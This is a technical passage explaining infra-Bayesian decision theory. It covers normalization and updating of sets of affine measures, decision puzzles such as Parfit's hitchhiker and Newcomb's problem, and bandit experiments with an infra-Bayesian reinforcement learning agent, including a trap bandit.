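An infinite outcome space allows worse behaviour. Let the outcomes be 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. For each n, take a pair with mass n on the outcome 1/n, no other mass and a constant of 0. Add a pair with no mass and a constant of 1, and complete the set. If each outcome x has utility x, the nth pair has the value n × 1/n = 1, so the lower expectation is 1. If the utility of the outcome 1/1000 is then reduced from 0.001 to 0, the pair with mass 1000 on that outcome has the value 0, and the lower expectation drops from 1 to 0.

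This set satisfies every other condition, including normalization. But however precisely an agent estimates its utilities, an even smaller error in the utility of some outcome could change the lower expectation from the best possible value to the worst.

The follow-up theory, which allows any bounded utility function, requires the lower expectation to be Lipschitz, so it has no counterpart to the √f belief. Instead of assuming that the outcome space is compact, it requires that for every ε there is a compact region such that changing utilities by up to d outside it changes the lower expectation by at most εd. If the outcomes are all the natural numbers, this excludes the belief that any of them might occur, because a compact region contains only finitely many numbers and the worst case could always lie outside it.

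### What normalization requires

A probability distribution gives the constant functions 0 and 1 the expected values 0 and 1. Appel and Kosoy likewise require E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1. Since E never falls when the utility function f rises, the lower expectation E(f) is then always between 0 and 1.

The value of the constant function 0 under any pair is b, so E(0) = 0 means that the set contains pairs with constants arbitrarily close to 0. It need not contain a pair whose constant is exactly 0, and the completed set for √f does not. The constant function 1 has the value λ + b under an a-measure, so E(1) = 1 means that the smallest λ + b among the minimal points is 1. Some pair attains this minimum because pairs whose λ + b is close to 1 have bounded scales and constants, and so lie in a compact set. Pairs with constants approaching 0 can instead have scales that grow without limit, and a sequence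 of such pairs has no limit.

Neither requirement fixes the scale λ of an individual pair. In the normalized belief for √f, λ takes every value from 0.5 upwards. When λ + b is at most 1, one can read a pair as a lottery in which the bettor plays for f with probability λ, receives 1 outright with probability b, and otherwise gets nothing. A pair with λ above 1 has no such reading, and Appel asked in the follow-up post how to interpret it. It causes no trouble in a calculation, because some pair with λ + b = 1 keeps the lower expectation from exceeding 1.

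In a normalized belief, the constant of a minimal point is at most 1. The pair with no mass and a constant of 1 gives every f the value 1, which is at least E(f), so every normalized belief contains it. A point with a larger constant would lie above this pair, so it would not be minimal.

### How to normalize a set

To normalize an inframeasure, replace every pair by

(m, b) ↦ (m, b − E(0)) / (E(1) − E(0)),

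where E is the lower expectation before the change. The subtraction affects only the constant, and the division affects both parts.

Consider the set containing S = (0.4, 0.2; 0.1) and T = (0.1, 0.2; 0.3), with their mixtures and everything above them. The smaller constant is 0.1, so E(0) = 0.1. The values of λ + b are 0.7 and 0.6, so E(1) = 0.6. Subtracting 0.1 from both constants and dividing by 0.5 gives

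S′ = (0.8, 0.4; 0) and T′ = (0.2, 0.4; 0.4).

S′ has scale 1.2 and T′ scale 0.6. The smallest constant is now 0, and the smallest λ + b is 1.

| Utility on red and black | Value under S | Value under T | E before | Value under S′ | Value under T′ | E after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
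| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

Normalization works like rescaling a utility function so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. It replaces each lower expectation E(f) with (E(f) − E(0)) / (E(1) − E(0)). In the example, the subtraction removes the expected value of 0.1 that the agent was guaranteed whatever the payoffs. The remaining values run from 0 to 0.5, and the division stretches that range to 0 to 1. The ranking of options stays the same, including the tie between a bet on red and a sure 0.5.

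Normalization matters when there is more than one hypothesis. Multiplying every pair in one hypothesis by 10 leaves its ranking of the agent's options unchanged, but the differences in value between those options count ten times as much in the agent's average. This has the same effect on choices as multiplying the hypothesis's prior weight by 10 relative to the others. Giving every hypothesis the same range, from 0 to 1, removes this ambiguity between scale and prior weight.

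Normalization applies the same subtraction and the same divisor to every pair in a set. S′ therefore still has twice the mass of T′, as S had relative to T. Rescaling each pair separately to a total mass of 1 would lose this ratio. Aryal and colleagues normalize this way after every update in their implementation, and compare the step to the division that makes a Bayesian's probabilities add up to 1 again.

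The subtraction leaves every minimal point an a-measure because none has a constant below E(0). Every other point is a minimal point plus an sa-measure, so it remains an sa-measure. If the original scales were bounded, the new ones are too, though the bound may be larger. In the example it rises from 0.6 to 1.2.

Normalization can fail when a minimal point has negative mass. For the set with the single minimal point (0.5, −0.2; 0.2), E(0) is 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from the constant term gives (0.5, −0.2; 0), which is not an sa-measure because its constant term is smaller than its negative mass of 0.2.

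### When normalization fails

The formula is undefined if E(0) = E(1), because the divisor is then 0. According to Appel and Kosoy's Proposition 6, this happens exactly when the set's only minimal point is (0, b), a pair with no mass. The lower expectation is then b for every utility function, so no choice changes it.

If (0, b) is the only minimal point, both constant functions have the value b, so E(0) = E(1). Conversely, suppose E(0) = E(1), and take a minimal point with λ + b = E(1). Its constant b is at least E(0) = E(1), so λ = 0 and b = E(0). Any other minimal point would have a constant at least as large, so it would be (0, b) plus an a-measure and therefore not minimal.

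This argument also depends on the condition on negative mass. Without it, the only minimal point could be (0.3, −0.3; 0.3). Both constant functions would then have the value 0.3 and the divisor would be 0, but a bet on red would be worth 0.6 and a bet on black 0, so the choice would still matter.

Bayesian conditioning fails in a similar way on an event of probability zero. Removing the other outcomes leaves no mass, so the rule gives 0 divided by 0. In a set of pairs, a member with no mass left causes this failure only if no other member has a lower constant.

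Suppose one member gave the observed event probability zero and became (0, 0; 0.2), while another became (0.2, 0.1; 0.3). The second pair lies above the first, so the lower expectation of every option is 0.2 and normalization fails, even though the second member considered the event possible. The agent is indifferent between its options, as it was before the observation, when every plan for this event had the same worst case of 0.2.

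If the constant of the pair without mass is 0.5, then E(0) = 0.3 and E(1) = 0.5, and normalization gives (0, 0; 1) and (1, 0.5; 0). The lower expectation is then 1 for a bet on red and 0.5 for a bet on black. The member that gave the event no mass only caps lower expectations at 1.

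## Updating on an observation

To update a belief, an agent applies the same change to every pair in the set and then normalizes the result. Let L be the observed event, written as a function that is 1 on outcomes that fit the observation and 0 on all others. The off-observation function g states how much value the agent would have obtained in each outcome that the observation rules out. The raw update is

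(m, b) ↦ (mL, b + m((1 − L)g)).

Here mL is the measure m without its mass outside the event. The term m((1 − L)g) is the expected value the removed mass contributed, and the update adds it to the constant. The agent then normalizes the set as usual, dividing by the new E(1) − E(0).

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the agent learns that outcome 3 did not occur. If it had occurred, the agent would have received 0.8, so g is 0.8 for that outcome. Before the observation, the agent's belief consists of two probability distributions, J and K, and their mixtures.

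| Step | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5; 0) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.2; 0) |
| Expected value from outcome 3 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Raw update | (0.4, 0.1; 0.4) | (0.1, 0.7; 0.16) |
| Normalized | (0.541, 0.135; 0.324) | (0.135, 0.946; 0) |

E(0) is the smaller constant, 0.16. The two values of λ + b are 0.9 and 0.96, so E(1) is 0.9. The normalization therefore divides by E(1) − E(0) = 0.74.

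The next table compares three options the agent might have after the observation. The middle columns show the results of the update with two values of g, and the last column shows the results of conditioning J and K separately by Bayes' rule.

| Payment | Before, with 0.8 on outcome 3 | Updated, g = 0.8 | Updated, g = 0 | Conditioned separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on outcome 1 | 0.26 | 0.135 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
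| 1 on outcome 2 | 0.5 | 0.459 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 on outcome 1, 0.1 on outcome 2 | 0.33 | 0.230 | 0.34 | 0.213 |

With g = 0.8, the observation doesn't change the ranking. With g = 0, the bets on outcomes 1 and 2 tie, and the option in the last row beats both. This ranking is right for an agent that would have received nothing in outcome 3, but not for this agent. Conditioning each distribution separately also ranks the last option first.

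### Why the ranking survives

Let f be a utility function on the remaining outcomes. A pair's value after the raw update is

m(Lf) + m((1 − L)g) + b = m(Lf + (1 − L)g) + b,

which is the original pair's value for a function that equals f inside the event and g outside it. Appel and Kosoy derive the update from this equation. The agent's belief covers all outcomes, so to evaluate a function that is defined only on some of them, the agent has to extend it to the rest, and g provides the extension.

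Their Proposition 14 relates the old lower expectation E to the updated one, written here as E_L:

E(Lf + (1 − L)g) = E((1 − L)g) + P · E_L(f),

where P is the divisor, E(L + (1 − L)g) − E((1 − L)g). In the example, the right-hand side is 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.459 = 0.5 for the bet on outcome 2 and 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.135 = 0.26 for the bet on outcome 1. Both match the values before the observation. The numbers 0.16 and 0.74 are the same for every f, so one option has a higher updated value than another exactly when it had a higher value in the original plan.

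For a single distribution μ, the update reduces to ordinary conditioning. There is only one constant, so normalization removes the term μ((1 − L)g) from it, whatever g is. Normalization then divides by the probability of the event, μ(L), so the updated expected value of f is μ(Lf)/μ(L). With J alone, the raw pair (0.4, 0.1; 0.4) becomes (0.8, 0.2; 0), which is J's conditional distribution. Aryal and colleagues used this special case to check their implementation.

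With both distributions in the set, the two constants differ, so no single subtraction can remove both. The result is no longer a set of probability distributions, because J's total mass is 0.676 and K's is 1.081, and J also has a constant of 0.324. No credal set would give the same lower expectations, because the lower expectation of a sure payment of 0.5 is 0.5 under any credal set but 0.541 under the updated belief. An agent can use the updated values to compare options but shouldn't read them as expected payments.

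A reader of the 2020 posts asked about estimating a train's position from noisy measurements, and imagined starting with three normal distributions and updating the measure for each. The reply was that the infra-Bayesian update is not the same as updating every distribution in a set, because distributions alone generally can't describe the result. Both were partly right, because the raw update treats each measure separately but also gives each one a constant, and the normalization depends on the whole set.

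An updated belief is still valid. Restricting a measure cannot increase its mass or make any part of it negative, and g is never negative, so every minimal point is still an a-measure. Appel and Kosoy prove that a bounded infradistribution stays bounded after the update unless the divisor is 0. For an unbounded infradistribution, the agent may also have to take the set's closure again.

### Noisy observations

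The theory takes expectations only of continuous functions, but a function that is 1 on an event and 0 elsewhere is often discontinuous. It is continuous when there are finitely many outcomes. It is also continuous when the event is that an agent observes a particular beginning of a history, because histories with that beginning are at least a fixed distance from all others. But if the outcome is a position on a line, the function for the event "to the left of 0.5" jumps at 0.5.

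Appel and Kosoy therefore let L be any continuous function with values between 0 and 1. L(x) is then the probability that outcome x would produce the observation, and g(x) is the value the agent would have obtained if x had occurred without producing it. To derive this rule, they add a yes-or-no variable that records whether the agent received the observation and update on "yes", which is an ordinary event.

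The formula stays the same. Suppose a witness reports that outcome 3 did not occur. The witness would say this with probability 0.9 after outcome 1 or 2, and with probability 0.2 after outcome 3. If the witness had said nothing, the agent would have received 0.8 in every case. The raw pairs are then

(0.36, 0.09, 0.10; 0.36) and (0.09, 0.63, 0.04; 0.192).

Outcome 3 keeps some mass because the witness may be wrong. J loses a total mass of 0.45, which adds 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 to its constant, and K loses 0.24, which adds 0.192.

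### What the divisor measures

Appel and Kosoy call P the probability of the event relative to g. It measures the value at stake in the event, which is how much the lower expectation rises when the payoff throughout the event changes from the worst possible to the best possible and the payoff outside it stays at g.

J gives the event "not outcome 3" a probability of 0.5, and K gives it 0.8. The divisor, 0.74, differs from both because the two lower expectations come from different distributions. J gives the lowest value when the agent gets the best payoff throughout the event, and K does when the agent gets the worst. In this example, the divisor is P = 0.5 + 0.3g, which equals the lowest probability in the set when g is 0 and the highest when g is 1. The same is true of every credal set, and for any other g the divisor lies between the two.

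Divisors multiply as ordinary conditional probabilities do. Suppose the agent next learns that outcome 1 did not occur either, and that it would have received 0.6 there. Updating the normalized pairs again gives a divisor of about 0.703. Ruling out both outcomes at once gives raw pairs with masses of 0.1 and 0.7 on outcome 2 and constants of 0.64 and 0.22, so the divisor is 0.74 − 0.22 = 0.52. This is the product of the divisors from the two separate updates, 0.74 and about 0.703, and the final pairs are also the same. Appel and Kosoy prove that two updates with the same g always have the same effect as one update on both observations together.

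### Updating a prior over several beliefs

According to Theorem 6, an agent with a prior over several infradistributions can update each one separately if it also multiplies each prior weight by that infradistribution's divisor and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the probability of the observation in place of the divisor.

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the set containing J and K and to the single distribution (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Their divisors are 0.74 and 0.4, so the new weights are 0.74/1.14 = 0.649 and 0.4/1.14 = 0.351. The bet on outcome 2 has an updated value of 0.459 under the set and 0.5 under the single distribution, and the average under the new weights is 0.474. Updating the mixture directly gives the same value. Before the observation, the bet was worth 0.5 under the set and 0.68 under the single distribution, which averages to 0.59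 under the original equal weights. The corresponding averages for the worst and best payoffs inside the event are 0.32 and 0.89, so the updated value is (0.59 − 0.32)/(0.89 − 0.32) = 0.474.

The new weights depend on g, which has no counterpart in Bayes' rule. The set's new weight would have been 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 if outcome 3 had been worth 0, and 0.8/1.2 = 0.667 if it had been worth 1. Two agents with the same prior but different g can therefore make the same observation and disagree about how strongly it supports a hypothesis.

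The choice of g can determine whether a hypothesis stays in the prior. For example, a set might contain (0, 0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), so that "not outcome 3" has a probability of either 0 or 0.2. The divisor is 0 if g is 0, 0.16 if g is 0.8 and 0.2 if g is 1. With g = 0, the hypothesis drops out of the prior because its worst case is 0 whatever the agent does next. Appel and Kosoy regard this as an advantage because an agent with a broad prior will not give up after a discouraging observation. It considers only the hypotheses under which its choices still matter.

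The agent can also skip normalization, leave the prior weights unchanged, and average the raw values, which ranks options the same way. Appel preferred this method in a later post, where he often had to update a belief on several overlapping events and then recombine the results. Normalizing each result by its own divisor would have made them incompatible.

### An excluded branch is not an impossible one

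Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment about a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take the traveller to the city only if the driver expects payment on arrival. Once in the city, the traveller would be better off keeping the money.

A reader of the 2020 post tried to apply the update rule to this case. The reader set up two environments, one in which the traveller is certain to pay and one in which the traveller is certain not to, and reasoned that arriving in the city makes the second logically impossible. When an agent's action contradicts an assumption about the agent built into an environment, the theory uses Nirvana, an imaginary outcome with infinite utility. The reader asked whether Nirvana applied here and could not see how to finish the calculation.

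Appel replied that the observation only rules out the desert, and that the update should record the utility of what happens there. In the non-paying environment, the traveller dies in the desert, which has a utility of 0. That environment therefore becomes a pair with no mass and a constant of 0.

If this pair were in the same set as the paying environment, every option would have a lower expectation of 0. Appel's full analysis instead gives each policy its own belief about what will happen. A traveller who will pay reaches the city with probability 0.99, and one who will refuse reaches it with probability 0.01. Being alive is worth 0.4 after paying and 0.5 after refusing. The table also shows two incorrect calculations for comparison.

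| Calculation after arriving in the city | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Death counts as 0 | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |
| Death counts as 1, as if it were impossible | 0.396 + 0.01 = 0.406 | 0.005 + 0.99 = 0.995 |
| Each policy's belief normalized separately | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The reader's mistake corresponds to the middle row, with the highest permitted utility in place of infinity. It counts the likelihood of death in the desert in favor of refusing. An easier mistake to make, shown in the last row, is to normalize each policy's belief separately. This turns both 0.99 and 0.01 into 1, which removes the reason to pay. The agent must subtract the same amount and use the same divisor for both policies.

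Nirvana does have a use in this problem if it is described with environments that each assume a fixed policy. A traveller who pays in the environment that assumes refusal contradicts that assumption and goes to Nirvana, but has only a 1% chance of surviving there to do so. If Nirvana is worth 100, the worst cases are correct, at 0.396 for paying and 0.005 for refusing. If it is worth only 1, the worst case for paying falls to 0.01. Appel considered this suspiciously close to 0.005 and warned that small changes to the problem could make the agent choose wrongly.

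Appel does recommend setting g to 1 for one kind of update, an update on the agent's own action. He argues that an agent that has chosen one action no longer cares what would have happened if it had chosen another. In his example, going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5, unless cosmic rays have corrupted the agent's decision, which makes the result worth 0. The agent's set contains one distribution in which it certainly goes left without cosmic rays, and one in which it certainly goes right because of them. With g = 1, updating on "left" gives these distributions values of 0.4 and 1 respectively, and updating on "right" gives 1 and 0. The worst cases are 0.4 for left and 0 for right, so the agent goes left, which is correct if going right really causes the cosmic rays. With g = 0, both worst cases would be 0.

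However, g = 1 also makes an action look good just because it is improbable. If the belief were a single distribution with probability 0.999 on going left and 0.001 on going right with cosmic rays, going right would be worth 0.999 and going left about 0.4. Appel answers that an agent should not assign a single probability to its own choice, since it can use a set that leaves the choice open.

### The cost of keeping the excluded value

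When an agent updates on an observation, g must reflect the agent's actual utilities and plan, as the coin example showed. Aryal and colleagues therefore set g equal to the function the agent uses to evaluate whole histories, so the updated belief depends on that function. If an observation excludes several outcomes, the constant holds only their combined value, so an agent whose utilities later change cannot calculate the new constant from the old one. It has to return to the belief it had before the observation. Two agents that want different things also cannot share an updated belief, even if they started with the same one.

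A fixed g would avoid this but sacrifice consistency. The best-prize rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) recommended in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* amounts to g = 1. For bets on events, this gives the formula of the Dempster–Shafer rule, which Pires describes as one of the two most widely supported rules. In the example with J and K, consider an option that pays 1 on outcome 1 and 0.4 on outcome 2. Before the observation, this option is worth 0.54 and the bet on outcome 2 is worth 0.5. After an update with g = 1, the option is worth 0.475 and the bet is worth 0.5. The agent would abandon its plan because it had assumed a payment of 1 where it would really have received 0.8.

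The rules of Hanany and Klibanoff also keep the plan, but they depend on which options are available after the observation, whereas the infra-Bayesian update does not. For example, adding the option that yields 1 and 0.4 does not change the updated versions of J and K.

The value of g does not have to be exact either. An error of at most d in g changes each raw constant by at most d times the mass that the observation removed. In the example, the bet on outcome 2 beats the option that pays 1 on outcome 1 and 0.1 on outcome 2 whenever g is above about 0.23, so a rough estimate of 0.8 is good enough. Precision matters most when two options are nearly tied, but choosing the wrong one then loses little value as judged by the original plan. The agent does need a plan for the excluded outcomes, which is a harder requirement, because without one there is no g to estimate.

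## Computing with finite sets of affine measures

An infradistribution contains infinitely many pairs, so a program needs a finite description of it. Aryal and colleagues wrote the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which stores only the extreme minimal points of its belief. It handles stateless problems, in which the agent faces the same choice every round and its earlier actions don't change the situation.

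### Storing and combining beliefs

The simplest belief contains a single affine measure. The program can combine beliefs in two ways. If the agent has grounds for weighting the beliefs, the program can form a classical mixture, which takes every combination of one affine measure from each belief and averages the measures within each combination using the prior weights. Otherwise, it can form a Knightian mixture, which is the union of the sets.

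Suppose a ball comes from one of two urns. The first is between 50% and 90% red, and the second is between 20% and 60% red. The table gives the lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 on the named colour.

| Bet | First urn | Second urn | Classical mixture, equal weights | Knightian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Black | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The classical mixture averages the two lower expectations, and the Knightian mixture takes the smaller one.

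Classical mixtures can need much more storage than unions. Mixing two beliefs with ten extreme points each gives up to 100 combinations, while their union has at most 20 points. Some of the combinations may be redundant. For example, averaging the urns' end points gives red probabilities of 0.35, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.75, of which only 0.35 and 0.75 are extreme.

Updating never lengthens the list, because the raw update is linear. If a pair is a mixture of two others, its update is the same mixture of their updates. In the example with J and K from the previous section, the midpoint (0.25, 0.4, 0.35; 0) becomes (0.25, 0.4; 0.28), which is the midpoint of the two updated pairs. A pair that lies above another stays above it or becomes equal to it, because the raw update maps sa-measures to sa-measures. Normalization applies the same subtraction and division to every pair, so it preserves these relations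 too. The list can get shorter, for example when two distributions differ only in how they divide mass between excluded outcomes of equal value.

### Histories and policies

Even with a short list, each measure covers every possible history, and 100 pulls of an arm that either pays or doesn't can produce 2¹⁰⁰ of them. The program avoids listing them by storing two numbers for each arm, the number of pulls N and the number of rewards R. This is enough if the arm pays with the same unknown probability every time, because the order of the rewards then carries no information. A measure is a list of possible reward probabilities pᵢ with weights cᵢ, and it gives any particular sequence with these totals the probability

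Σᵢ cᵢ pᵢᴿ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻ᴿ.

Suppose the reward probability is 0.3 or 0.7, with equal weights, and the arm has given a reward in two of three pulls. The two terms are 0.5 × 0.063 and 0.5 × 0.147, so the weight on 0.7 rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The next pull then gives a reward with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With several arms, the program can keep separate counts and weights for each one, as long as one arm's results give no information about the others.

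To choose an action, the agent goes through a grid of candidate policies. Some of them randomize, unlike the policies in the 2020 theory. For each policy, the agent calculates the value under every stored affine measure and takes the smallest. It selects the policy whose smallest value is highest and draws an action from it. The environment receives both the action and the policy, so it can include a predictor that responds to the policy. The agent then updates its affine measures on what it observes and normalizes them.

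### Bandits with and without known probabilities

A bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown rewards, as in a row of slot machines. Aryal and colleagues first ran their agent on four ordinary two-armed bandits, in which the second arm was better by different amounts. They gave the agent a single affine measure containing the same grid of reward probabilities, with the same uniform prior, as a Bayesian agent. With matched random seeds, the two agents had identical curves for regret and for the probability of choosing the second arm.

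This is a useful check on the code, but it does not test the constant b, which normalization removes when there is only one affine measure.

In the second experiment, an unknown and possibly adversarial process changed the reward probabilities before every pull. The agent knew only that the first arm's probability was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second arm's between 0.4 and 0.8. Maximin selects the second arm because it guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per pull, compared with 0.3 for the first. Aryal and colleagues compared this infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents whose priors put all their weight on one corner of the permitted region. The infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case regret was lower than that of the Bayesian agents.

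The comparison depends on the choice of prior. A Bayesian who is certain that the first arm is better will pull it, but one with a uniform prior expects 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, so it pulls the second, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the intervals alone do not determine a prior.

Regret also differs from the criterion that the agent maximizes. The next table includes a policy that pulls the first arm with probability 3/8.

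| | Always first arm | Always second arm | First arm with probability 3/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret per pull if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Regret per pull if the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1875 |
| Lowest expected reward per pull | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3625 |

The mixed policy has the smallest worst-case regret, but it is not the maximin policy because its guaranteed reward is lower. The maximin policy happens to have lower regret than always pulling the first arm.

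The agent keeps pulling the second arm even if the first appears to give more reward, since a hostile process could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward. The worst case for each future pull does not depend on what has happened so far, so the agent would make the same choices with or without the constants.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one. In the version that Aryal and colleagues used, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. Otherwise the opaque box is empty. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, a predictor with accuracy α predicts this choice with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The expected reward is

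10(p(2α − 1) + 1 − α) + (1 − p) = p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α.

This rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls when α is below 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. At 0.55, every policy is worth $5.50. The agent's choices and rewards, averaged over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, matched this calculation. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent also behaved optimally in several related problems, some of which require a randomized policy.

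An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in them. An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes one box, because that choice is evidence that the $10 is there. Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent also takes one box but has a better model of the causal structure. But the program starts with this model, including all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. With every probability known, maximin reduces to ordinary expected value, so any agent that compared the expected values of whole policies would make the same choice. The program doesn't update the model after observations, so the constant doesn't affect its choice.

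### The trap bandit

Only the last experiment combines learning with a worst case over several affine measures. At the start of each run, one of two arms, chosen at random with equal probability, gets a reward probability of 0.7, and the other gets 0.3. The world is also either safe or risky. In a safe world, each arm gives a reward of 1 with its assigned probability and 0 otherwise. In a risky world, pulling the 0.7 arm sometimes results in a loss of 1,000.

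The infra-Bayesian agent has one affine measure for safe worlds and one for risky worlds, and does not weight them. Within each measure, it has an ordinary prior over which arm is better. The Bayesian agents have the same prior over the arms but also assign a probability to the world being risky. Greedy agents always choose the arm with the highest current value. A Bayesian agent that uses Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true.

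| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
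| 1% | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.82 |

Regret here is how much less total expected reward an agent gets than one that knows the true world. Aryal and colleagues do not state the probability of a catastrophe or the number of pulls, but the regrets fit a probability of 0.01 and runs of 100 pulls. The expected reward from pulling the trap is then 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the 0.3 from the other arm. A median regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one pull of the trap, and 960 to 100 pulls. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls.

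So in the median run, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the better arm once and the worse arm 99 times, whether the world is safe or risky. It learns which arm gives a reward more often and then avoids that arm, because any trap would be there. This avoids a large loss in risky worlds but gives up more than half of the available reward in safe ones.

A pull is worth at most 0.3 on average in a risky world and at least 0.3 in a safe one, so the risky measure sets the worst case for every policy. The agent therefore makes the same choices as a Bayesian who is certain that there is a trap, rather than weighing the two possibilities. This explains why its results match those of the greedy Bayesian with a prior of 0.99.

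A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is better and gives a risky world probability r values the better arm at 0.7 − 10r and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the better arm whenever r is above 0.04. A Bayesian with even odds on a risky world would have been just as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The large gap in the table therefore depends on a prior that is wrong and gives a risky world a probability below 0.04.

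The experiment shows that worst-case choice protects an agent from a badly chosen weight on a known danger. It does not test non-realizability, the problem that motivated the theory, because both agents have the true world among their hypotheses. Even with maximin, an agent whose hypotheses included no risky worlds would have had no protection.

If the agent evaluates whole runs, with utilities rescaled to between 0 and 1, the constant can affect its choices only after a catastrophe. The safe measure has no mass left at that point, because a catastrophe cannot happen in a safe world. Without the constant, the safe measure would give both arms the value 0, the lowest possible, and the agent would have to choose at random. With the constant, the safe measure's value is at least as high as that of any continuation under the risky measure, so the risky measure still determines the agent's choice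 and the agent avoids the trap.

Such cases are rare, given the catastrophe rate of 0.040. Aryal and colleagues did not report values of b or compare their agent with one that lacked the constant, so it is unclear from the experiment how much the constant contributed. The coin example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS would test the constant more directly, because the choice there depends on it.

### Limits and the choice of benchmark

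The program works only with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and it leaves out signed measures, which the agent doesn't need to evaluate options. The restriction to stateless problems is more serious because much of the argument for the constant concerns plans whose later steps depend on earlier observations. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions under Knightian uncertainty to future work. Continuous state spaces and function approximation, which most practical reinforcement learning relies on, also remain open.

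They also note that their agent's regret is linear, meaning it can grow in proportion to the number of pulls. In a safe trap bandit, the agent loses about 0.4 on almost every pull and never improves. However, they measure regret against the best policy for the true world, which an agent preparing for the worst case cannot match in general. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) instead measures regret against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. In the bandit where the first arm's unknown probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8, that guarantee is 0.4 per pull. By this standard, always pulling the second arm has no positive expected regret, even when the first arm would have paid 0.7 on average.

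An agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true still has to learn. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies this problem with hypotheses that assign a credal set to each arm. In each round, an adversary picks a distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to the chosen arm, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. For a class of problems with linear rewards and linear constraints on the average outcome, the paper gives an algorithm whose regret after T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem's description.

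A simpler version of the algorithm, with regret of about T^(2/3), plays one arm for a whole block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It evaluates each arm by the worst average outcome consistent with the observations so far. These evaluations are optimistic at first because the algorithm has not yet observed what the adversary can do. When a block's average falls outside the range it had allowed for, the algorithm widens that range. It doesn't have to identify the true hypothesis completely, since possibilities that the adversary never uses don't hurt its performance.

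This learner uses no constants. It stores an ellipsoid that describes the range of average outcomes, whereas Aryal and colleagues' agent stores a list of affine measures. The learner's efficiency depends on the restricted form of the hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak proved that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for any of them would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems widely believed to have none.

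## How these sets extend credal sets, and when a credal set is enough

Replacing each distribution μ in a credal set with the pair (μ, 0), then taking the upper completion, gives an infradistribution. For example, the urn with between 30% and 45% red balls gives the pairs (p, 1 − p; 0) for every p from 0.30 to 0.45, and everything above them.

Upper completion does not change lower expectations, so E(f) is still the smallest expected value of f over the credal set. Every μ remains a minimal point, because no distribution with a constant of 0 lies above another. The minimal points of the completed set are therefore exactly the original credal set, so different credal sets give different beliefs. The other conditions also hold, since every minimal point has scale 1 and no negative mass, and E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1.

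The completed set also contains distributions from outside the credal set, but only with a positive constant. An urn with 50% red balls enters as (0.5, 0.5; 0.05), because it has 0.05 less mass on black than (0.45, 0.55; 0). The smallest constant that admits a distribution is the amount of mass one would have to move to turn it into a member of the credal set. If that distribution is the true one, the expected value of an option with payoffs between 0 and 1 can fall below its lower expectation by at most this constant. For example, if the urn really has 50% red balls, a bet on black is worth 0.50, which is 0.05 below its lower expectation of 0.55.

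### The crisp case

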